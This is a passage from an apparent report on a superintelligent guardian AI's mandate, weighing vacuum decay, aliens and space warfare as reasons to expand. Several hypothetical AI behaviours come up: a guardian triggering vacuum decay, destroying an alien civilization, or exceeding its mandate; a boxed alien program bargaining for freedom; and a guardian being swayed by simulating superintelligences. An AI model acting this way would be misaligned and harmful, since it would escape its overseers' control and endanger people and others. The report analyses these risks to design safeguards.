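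The arguments on both sides look hasty. Four of those who said zero reasoned that if decay could be triggered, it would have happened already, but a designed arrangement might be one that never occurs in nature. The confident minority reasoned that advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow, but the laws may allow a configuration that there is no way to prepare. Some physicists declined to take part for fear that journalists would use the results against existing colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry lowered some of the answers they received.

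The author of *Destroying the universe* considered the methods physicists have discussed and gives these personal estimates:

| Source of the instability | Our vacuum is metastable in this way | If so, an advanced civilization could trigger decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Higgs field | 70% | About 15% | 10% |
| Unknown physics of quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Either | About 90% | | About 25% |

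For the Higgs field, the author sees no reliable way to produce the required state, even with extremely advanced technology. The difficulty is the precision required rather than the energy. Tiny black holes might start the decay instead, but specialists disagree about whether they could, and making them would seem to need galaxy-scale engineering. The author thinks success is very unlikely with the resources of Earth or the Solar System. The author admits that the quantum-gravity row, which contributes more than half of the total, is mostly guesswork.

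### If the vacuum decays by itself

A guardian can do nothing about spontaneous decay, because it can't change the shape of the energy curve. Andreassen and colleagues add that unknown physics at very high energies could open new routes to decay, so there is no sensible way to put a lower limit on the vacuum's lifetime. This makes the danger more uncertain but no more preventable. An open list of catastrophes would include spontaneous decay, but including it would not lead the guardian to do anything.

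### If people or their machines trigger it

A guardian could help prevent someone from triggering vacuum decay by banning attempts and enforcing the ban. It would have to be present wherever someone could make an attempt, because the wall of the resulting bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light and reach a more distant guardian at almost the same time as the news.

For the next 200 years, the risk of someone triggering vacuum decay hardly widens the guardian's job, because nobody outside the Solar System will have the means and probably nobody inside it will either. Reviewing unusual physics experiments before anyone builds them would be enough. Prevention becomes difficult once there are independent colonies. Either a guardian would have to go with each one, as the nightwatchman proposal suggests, or people would have to wait to found colonies until they know whether decay can be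 triggered.

The ban must also apply to the guardian. In his 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting a disaster like this is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. A guardian with a duty to prevent astronomical suffering could decide to do the same. A guardian that studied decay thoroughly to prevent it would also be the most likely to discover how to cause it. The safest wording forbids everyone, including the guardian, from trying to cause decay, whatever the reason.

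### If aliens trigger it

Aliens could have started a bubble already, and we would have no way of knowing. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one disaster per billion years puts the chance that a bubble arrives during a 200-year term at no more than 1 in 5 million. The limit is less reassuring over a billion years, and it would fail if civilizations able to trigger decay are only now becoming common.

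A guardian couldn't police aliens it hadn't found. The only protection would be to place settlements beyond each other's cosmic event horizons, so that no single bubble could reach them all. Settling other planets, other stars or even Andromeda wouldn't help, because gravity holds our group of galaxies together. Settlers would have to go further out, and galaxies a few tens of millions of light-years away will take something like 100 billion years to drift out of reach. Even then, each settlement could have its own dangerous neighbours. This wouldn't protect people on Earth, though humanity might outlive them.

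### The survivors at the frontier

*Destroying the universe* ends with a model in which people settle everything they can reach and some settlers trigger decay. Settlers leave home at the speed of light. Each galaxy they reach has some chance of starting a bubble of decay, which also spreads at the speed of light. The model uses a map that expands with the universe, with the event horizon at distance 1.

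With the frontier at distance 1, a galaxy is lost when the distance from home to a trigger, plus the distance from that trigger to the galaxy, is less than 1. The triggers that could destroy it lie inside an ellipsoid with home at one focus and the galaxy at the other. For a galaxy at distance r from home, the ellipsoid takes up (1 − r²)/8 of the whole volume. This share falls from 1/8 at home to almost nothing near the frontier. If settlers trigger N bubbles on average, the galaxy survives with probability e^(−N(1 − r²)/8).

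| Bubbles expected | Settled galaxies that survive | Chance that the home galaxy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 64% | 29% |
| 100 | 11% | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | Practically zero |

When the number of bubbles, N, is large, about 12/N of the galaxies survive, nearly all of them at the frontier, where a bubble that starts behind them never catches up. With 20 billion galaxies within reach and a 1 in 1,000 chance that each one starts a bubble, about 12,000 would survive. A guardian with the potential mandate might find this encouraging, since 12,000 galaxies are worth more than one, but a guardian asked to protect the people it started with should find it appalling.

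Settlers slow enough for decay bubbles to outrun them lose nearly every galaxy they settle. Settlers can stay ahead only if their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, exceeds e^(−τ/T), where τ is the time from a galaxy's settlement until someone there can trigger decay and T, about 14 billion years, is the timescale on which the universe expands. If τ is 100,000 years, they need more than 99.999 per cent of the speed of light. If guardians could prevent anyone from triggering decay for a billion years after each galaxy is settled, 93 per cent would be enough.

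The settlers themselves cause the bubbles in this model, which weakens its apparent case for leaving quickly. If nobody left, people would have only one galaxy to ruin, and only aliens could trigger other bubbles. Prevention is also worth more than speed. Halving each galaxy's chance of starting a bubble doubles the number that survive. To save most of them, the expected number of bubbles in the whole reachable universe would have to be only a few.

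### Unlimited harm and unlimited measures

A guardian that multiplies probabilities by stakes could use vacuum decay to justify almost anything. On Bostrom's figure of 10³² possible lives, lowering the chance of decay by 1 in 10²² saves an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical, because even a tiny chance of harm outweighs any certain loss if the harm is big enough.

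The calculation depends on an effect of 1 in 10²², which nobody can estimate or even confirm would reduce the risk. Taking another star system might help the guardian watch for dangerous experiments, but it might also create another place where one could happen, or start a war in which somebody wants to end everything. Stakes this large magnify errors in the estimate as much as benefits, so the answer depends on what effect is assumed.

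The 25 per cent estimate is the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger decay, not the chance that one would try. It is still high enough to justify measures that have a clear effect and require limited sacrifice. A ban on attempts is one such measure, because hardly anybody has a reason to destroy the universe. Delaying independent colonies while physicists work on the question is another, because a 200-year delay would sacrifice almost nothing. Open-ended expansion doesn't qualify, because it would use resources without limit and could either raise or lower the danger. A drafter can write the ban as a fixed rule and leave "minimize the chance of vacuum decay" out of the guardian's goal.

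On the estimates in *Destroying the universe*, better measurements would not settle whether vacuum decay can be triggered. The estimated chance that it can is about 25 per cent. Proof that the Higgs field is stable would lower this to about 16 per cent, and proof that the Standard Model makes the field metastable would raise it to about 26. Better values for the top-quark mass, which would help determine whether the field is stable, may come in the early 2030s from an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, and a future electron–positron collider could measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV. Finding a small, evaporating black hole left over from the early universe would rule out black holes as a trigger, lowering the chance from 25 to about 22 per cent.

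To take vacuum decay off the list, physicists would need to show that no lower vacuum exists, or that nobody could ever prepare the state that starts the decay. Showing either requires a theory of quantum gravity, and according to the essay there is very little prospect of one being confirmed soon. Half the physicists in the survey likewise asked for theory beyond the Standard Model. A guardian confined to the Solar System for a 200-year term can rely on that review of experiments to handle the threat. A guardian with no end date would have to keep vacuum decay on the list, with the ban as its only standing instruction.

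## Alien civilizations and distant AI as reasons to expand

Expanding into space might help a superintelligence defend against a hostile civilization, or against an AI that such a civilization had built and perhaps not survived, though it wouldn't help against vacuum decay. Stopping an attack requires detecting it first, and telescopes, outposts and interceptors all take matter and room. A superintelligence charged with preventing an open-ended list of catastrophes can't rule out an attack, so the case for expansion depends heavily on how small the chance of one is.

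### Is anybody there?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that it should have produced many civilizations even if each star had only a modest chance of hosting intelligent life, yet we see none. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

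Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute the paradox to using a single best guess for each factor in estimates of the number of civilizations. They imagine nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws make the whole product tiny.

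"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives every factor in the Drake equation a range that reflects current knowledge. The widest range is for the chance that life starts on a suitable planet, which varies over dozens of powers of ten. The resulting mean is 27 million civilizations in our galaxy, but the median is 0.32, and the chance that we are alone is 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations raises these chances to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low ends use only searches of nearby stars for signals, while the high ends assume that settlers would have reached us by now and that we would have noticed them.

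The result depends mainly on how likely life is to begin, so someone who thinks life starts easily can reject it. But when Sandberg and colleagues used the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41 per cent.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson, Martin and colleagues, bases its argument on when humanity appeared. The paper assumes that life has to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take longer than its planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ. The paper uses 6 as a middle value for n, so a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, most civilizations should arise far in the future, which makes ours look surprisingly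 early.

Their explanation is that "loud" or "grabby" civilizations will soon fill the universe. These expand fast, last indefinitely, visibly change the space they hold and leave no room in it for newcomers, so a civilization like ours has to arise before they come. The model has three parameters. They estimate how often loud civilizations start by treating our own date as a typical starting date, and they take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They infer that expansion is close to the speed of light because we see no alien territory. We would see slow expanders as large patches in the sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does.

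By these estimates, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model has two weak points. First, if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, then we aren't early and there is little to explain, though Hanson's group reply that you would have to rule out such planets almost completely. Second, the model assumes that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this, arguing that machines could spread while leaving only faint signs. An empty sky would then be good evidence against civilizations that consume whole galaxies, but much weaker evidence against machines that spread quietly. The paper favours searching for alien objects nearby, for instance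 in detailed spacecraft photographs of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues also allow for faint signs, and say that if alien territory looks only subtly different, astronomers should find long circular arcs in the sky at its borders.

The two estimates differ on how common civilizations are in the universe, but both imply that we have few, if any, near neighbours. If loud civilizations are 100,000 or more galaxies apart, the Milky Way is very unlikely to contain one. A guardian with a 200-year term therefore has very little to fear from them. If we are equally likely to meet one at any time in the next 200 million years, the chance of meeting it during the term is one in a million. On Hanson's model, a guardian with no end date should expect a meeting.

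### A dangerous message

An alien civilization could harm us using only a transmitter. The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued in 2018 that nobody can be certain of making a complex message from space safe. People could print out a short text or a picture, but anything longer would need a computer to display and analyse it, and might contain a program. They considered running the program in isolation, on a computer on the Moon with bombs attached. It could still communicate with the people guarding it, and might offer them a cure for cancer in return for a little more freedom. People would have to destroy such a message or accept the risk. Hippke and Learned thought the risk was small, and a friendly sender might have a lot to teach us.

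Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, mentions two versions of an attack by alien message. In one, the message is a program that installs an alien AI on whatever machine downloads it. In the other, the message contains instructions for building a device that seems useful but is really a bomb.

If taking territory affects this risk at all, it increases it, because every settlement with a radio dish is another place where somebody might run the program. If each of 1,000 colonies had a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of doing so, the chance that at least one did in a given century would be 63 per cent. A rule about what people may do with a message would help, and the named-threat mandate nearly supplies one. Aliens aren't on its list, but if dangerous AI is, the mandate covers an AI that people on Earth build from alien instructions. The rule should also bind the guardian,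 because a program that took over the guardian would do far more harm than one that took over a laboratory.

### Influence without contact

A distant mind might influence a guardian without sending it anything, as another of Yudkowsky's Arbital entries describes. Suppose the guardian's goal refers to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and it asks what sort of world is probably producing them. A superintelligence in another galaxy could work out that machines like this probably exist, simulate one of them a great many times, and reward the simulated copies for doing what it wants. The guardian can't tell whether it is the original. If it decides it is probably a copy, it has a reason to please whoever runs the simulation, even though the two are too far apart to ever exchange a signal.

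This doesn't require much belief in aliens. Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody is running a million simulated copies of it. If it weights each possible copy by the chance that the copy exists, it will conclude that it is 1,000 times more likely to be a simulated copy than the original. Philosophers disagree about whether to count that way. On the main alternative, the chance of being a copy stays at about 1 in 1,000, but that would still be enough to influence the guardian if the simulators promised a large enough reward.

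Neither distance nor territory protects a guardian from this kind of pressure. One that owned a galaxy would be as open to it as one that owned a few telescopes, and would be a more attractive target because it could do more for whoever applied the pressure. The remedies are in the guardian's design. Its goal can refer to real people on Earth, whatever its inputs show. Yudkowsky would also prefer that an AI not reason about distant superintelligences in any detail. That advice is hard to follow under the survival and potential mandates, because a guardian that has to defend against aliens has to think hard about what they would do. Under the named-threat mandate, it can leave the subject alone.

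In a 2024 paper, Bostrom takes a more hopeful view of distant minds. He thinks there may be a "cosmic host" of powerful beings whose preferences and agreements settle how things go at the largest scale. It might consist of older civilizations, their AIs, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. He suggests we have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms.

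Nobody knows the host's norms, so people could not check a guardian's guesses about them. A guardian might infer that the host disapproves of land-grabs, or that the host expects every newcomer to settle its share. The mandate's drafters could let the guardian treat such guesses as a reason to hold back, but never as a reason to take more than the mandate allows.

### The security case for expansion

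Territory in space could help defend against visitors and weapons. Stone, who favors settling the stars very slowly, admits that aliens weaken the cautious strategies, because staying home would not stop others from filling the galaxy or triggering vacuum decay. Expansion might also provide early warning of an attack, room to intercept it, and territory that rivals would otherwise claim.

Warning time depends on distance. A weapon launched from L light-years away at a fraction v of the speed of light arrives L × (1/v − 1) years after the light from its launch.

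| Launched from | Warning at 90 per cent of light speed | Warning at 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 100 light-years away | 11 years | 1 year |
| The far side of our galaxy | 8,300 years | 760 years |
| Andromeda | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

These are upper limits, since the defender might miss the launch and see the missile only when it passes a sensor. A missile is much easier to deflect when it is far from Earth. To make one travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light miss the Earth, a sentinel one light-year out has to push it sideways by only about 18 centimetres a second. At one light-hour, roughly the distance of Saturn at its nearest, the push has to be about 1.6 kilometres a second. A missile with thrusters can correct its course, so the real figures are higher, but the push needed still grows as the missile gets closer.

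This is a good argument for sentinels, but not for taking other stars. Ten light-years out, the push would be about 2 centimetres a second, only a small improvement on 18. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first light-year, which is still within the Sun's territory, since the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the Solar System, extends most of the way there. The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached much the same view in *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) and called watching the Oort cloud an important part of humanity's security.

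To estimate how much territory a late start would lose to another civilization, suppose we will meet a loud one in 200 million years, the early end of Hanson's range, and both frontiers advance at nearly the speed of light. If people leave 200 years late, the border where the two meet moves about 100 light-years towards us, out of a distance of 200 million. We lose about 1.5 parts in a million of the volume, or about a sixth of one galaxy in a territory of 100,000 galaxies. That is some 40 times what we would lose to the expansion of the universe over the same delay, but it is still a tiny loss in return for two centuries of thought.

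A rival from Earth, however, would reach every star first if it left 200 years before the guardian and travelled at the same speed. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, will have a high chance of an unbeatable lead, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. If the commenter is right, the urgent race is between people and machines in this Solar System, and a guardian could stop it from starting without going further than the Sun.

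### The dark forest

Naudé argues that we should prepare because any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, and it will be dangerous to us. He bases the danger partly on the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu in which every civilization is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, and the safe response to finding another hunter is to shoot.

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that civilizations are too far apart and too different to build trust, so none can be sure of another's intentions. The second is that none can be sure another won't suddenly overtake it in technology, so even a primitive civilization might become a threat. Naudé models the choice as a game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays silent. If Earth broadcasts, an alien civilization can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking destroys Earth and frees the aliens from a possible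 future attack, whereas replying or staying silent gains them nothing. They therefore strike, so Earth does best to stay silent. When he reverses the roles, Earth would also strike the aliens if they held back.

The result follows from the assumed payoffs. The strike uses no resources, can't fail and brings no revenge, and talking gains nothing. Suppose instead that the strike is still worth 1, but launching it uses up 0.1 and there is a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 100 in damage. The expected value is then 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1, so the aliens do better to leave us alone. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Naudé notes that a strike may give away the attacker's position. He also warns that the whole picture may reflect human biases, since AIs that never went through our evolution might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other.

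His claim that humanity is almost certainly not alone has weaker support. He reaches it by multiplying a huge number of planets by a guessed 1 per cent chance of intelligent life, the kind of reasoning that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed to be overconfident.

From this Naudé concludes that we should develop AI faster and keep the economy growing until we can expand into the galaxy. His other argument is that settling one's neighbourhood may be a prudent form of self-defence. But the two arguments conflict. If the galaxy is full of hidden, hostile civilizations, then dismantling asteroids and launching probes at a good fraction of the speed of light would be among the most dangerous things a young civilization could do. Naudé cites a warning from Seth Baum and two co-authors that humanity should avoid looking like "a rapidly expansive civilization". A guardian that believed in the dark forest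 ought to stay at home and avoid attracting attention. Even that might not help much, because oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a detectable sign of life for more than two billion years, and nobody has attacked us yet.

### Lasers, missiles and fleets

Whether anyone would attack depends partly on whether an attack would succeed. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a November 2025 essay, Millidge imagines a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, each controlled by a mature civilization that uses the energy of all its stars. Like Stone, he expects war in space to favour the defender, and he thinks a prepared defender would almost certainly survive. He says he isn't a physicist and could be wrong on particular points. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, went through the argument in a 2026 episode.

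Lasers are one of three weapons an attacker could use, and they give no warning because no signal can arrive before the beam does. Wiblin says that a galaxy-wide laser system might put 10³⁵ watts on a target as small as a planet. It takes about 10³² joules to blow the Earth apart, so the beam would do it in about a millisecond (he says a few microseconds, which seems to be a slip).

This step deserves checking, because light spreads. A beam from a circular mirror or array of width D, at wavelength λ, makes a spot at distance L whose radius is about 1.22 × λ × L / D. For a laser with a wavelength of a micrometre:

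| Distance | Width of the array | Radius of the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the Solar System (120 times the distance from Earth to the Sun) | 1 km | 22 km |
| Andromeda | 1,000 km | 29 million km |
| Andromeda | 96 million km | 300 km |

A modest array could hit a town from the edge of the Solar System, but an array 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would light up a disc thousands of times wider than the Earth. To shrink the spot to a few hundred kilometres, the size Millidge has in mind, the array would have to be nearly two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun and keep its shape to a fraction of a micrometre. A civilization that had enclosed its stars in machinery might manage that, but this assumes far more than a large mirror. An anonymous online critique points out the problem but gives a width at least 1,000 times too large.

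The beam's spreading wouldn't save the Earth. If the 10³⁵ watts came from arrays 1,000 kilometres wide, the planet would catch less than a millionth of the light, but that would still be about 100 billion times as much as it gets from the Sun. The beam would destroy the Earth in a few hours instead of a millisecond.

A target can protect itself by changing course at random. An attacker in Andromeda sees where things were 2.5 million years ago, and the shot takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict the paths of planets and stars over that time, but not the path of a habitat that keeps changing course. Random movement also works against an attacker at the edge of the Solar System. Light takes almost 17 hours to travel in from there, so the total delay is 33 hours. In that time, a habitat that had changed its speed by one metre a second would be 120 kilometres from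 its expected position, well outside a 22-kilometre spot.

Unlike lasers, missiles can steer, but the light from their launch arrives before they do, and the defender only has to deflect them slightly. Invasion fleets do worst because they have to slow down. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge points out that a fleet has to carry its braking fuel all the way, and that while it brakes its exhaust points at the defenders it is trying to surprise, probably for thousands of years. Even a perfect rocket, with light for exhaust, would need about 3.4 tonnes of fuel for every tonne it brought to rest from 90 per cent of the speed of light. Braking with a magnetic sail saves the fuel but still gives off a glow.

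A civilization scattered among billions of small moving habitats would be very hard to destroy; Millidge compares it to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

*Colder Wars*, an essay on the same question, concludes that the attacker has the advantage. Its attacker sneaks into the outer Solar System rather than firing from another galaxy. There may be 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres wide there, and the attacker sends some of them towards the Earth, perhaps with lasers dug into them for protection. Deterrence also fails, because nobody can tell who launched a rock from our own system. The essay lists some advantages for the defender, such as oceans to absorb heat and no limit on armour, and leaves it unclear which side would win if both used lasers. In 2017 Millidge also called planets "a deathtrap" in a space war. He and the essay agree that people on planets are easy to kill, but differ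 on whether people would still be living on planets.

Wiblin takes some comfort from the Earth not having been wiped out in the past billion years, and from the prospect that within 1,000 years we could probably have backups in random orbits around the Sun. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because we could only observe an Earth that had survived. Our survival is poor evidence about vacuum decay for the same reason. A survey of 100,000 galaxies is better evidence. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

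Millidge assumes two equal sides, but a guardian with one star would have about one hundred-billionth of the energy of an attacker that owned a galaxy. Taking ten neighbouring stars would raise that to one ten-billionth, which would help only if defence needed about that small a fraction of the attacker's energy. Against a rival with a handful of stars, a civilization spread widely through the Solar System could probably hold out alone. The security case therefore supports habitats and sentinels around the Sun. Expanding further would add little security until the guardian owned a good part of the galaxy, and it could put off that decision for a very long time. Most estimates of the time it takes to settle a galaxy are around 10 million years, so if Hanson's aliens are 200 million years away, the guardian could wait and still finish in time.

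### First come, first kept

When defence takes few resources, a small guardian can hold its home, but anyone who takes an empty galaxy can also keep it. Wiblin expects a land-grab lasting a few million years, after which each galaxy belongs to whoever got there first. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one.

A guardian with the survival mandate can take this as good news, since it can ignore neighbours who can't gain by attacking. A guardian with the potential mandate may instead conclude that it will never get back any galaxy it leaves empty. Given the figures above, aliens are a poor reason to expand quickly, but they are some reason to expand eventually.

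The same permanence is a reason for care, because a guardian that set out with a bad code would keep its galaxies as securely as one with a good code. Wiblin adds that taking the galaxy is good only if we are better than whoever would have taken it later. People can hardly know yet whether we are.

If defence turned out not to have the advantage over attack, the security case for expansion would be stronger because waiting would be more dangerous for a guardian. It would also be weaker because distant colonies would be harder to hold and would draw attacks sooner.

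### Harmless neighbours

So far this report has treated aliens only as dangers, which is the only way a guardian that protects humanity alone can see them. Suppose such a guardian finds a civilization of 8 billion at another star and judges that the aliens have a one in a million chance of someday exterminating us. Destroying them would save 8,000 human lives in expectation. If the guardian gives the aliens' lives no weight and is sure that nobody will retaliate, it will destroy them. Most people would call that an atrocity, but the guardian would have followed the survival mandate exactly.

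Expansion can do harm without violence. In Hanson and colleagues' model, loud civilizations prevent new ones from arising in the space they hold. An alien guardian that had secured the Milky Way a billion years ago, even for good defensive reasons, would have prevented humans from arising. People who want their guardian to take the galaxy for safety's sake have to either accept preventing other civilizations in the same way or have it leave living planets, and some space around them, alone.

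Expansion could also create the enemy it was meant to guard against. Another civilization watching our frontier approach would see industry at one star after another and have to guess at its purpose, which is the uncertainty behind the dark forest hypothesis. If that civilization had its own guardian with an open-ended list of threats, the guardian would add us to it. Each side might start with a one-in-a-million suspicion and, after a few rounds of sensible precautions, end up in a real war. Our guardian would count its outposts as reducing risk, but it would be right only if it had also estimated how they looked to the other civilization.

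Bostrom's argument about the cosmic host supports the same conclusion. He thinks it may be both wrong and imprudent for a newcomer to insist that its own norms prevail, particularly when others may be far older and stronger. One can accept that insisting may be imprudent without believing in the host.

A few rules in the guardian's charter can deal with much of this. The guardian may observe anything, but may not send machines to a system with life in it. It may use force only against an attack that is under way, and only within a fixed distance of people's homes. It must give alien lives enough weight that no small reduction in human risk can justify taking them, and it must let people decide whether to make contact. If a neighbour really were preparing to strike, these rules would keep the guardian from preventing the launch. At 100 light-years, we would have between one and eleven years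 of warning of a missile, and none of a laser.
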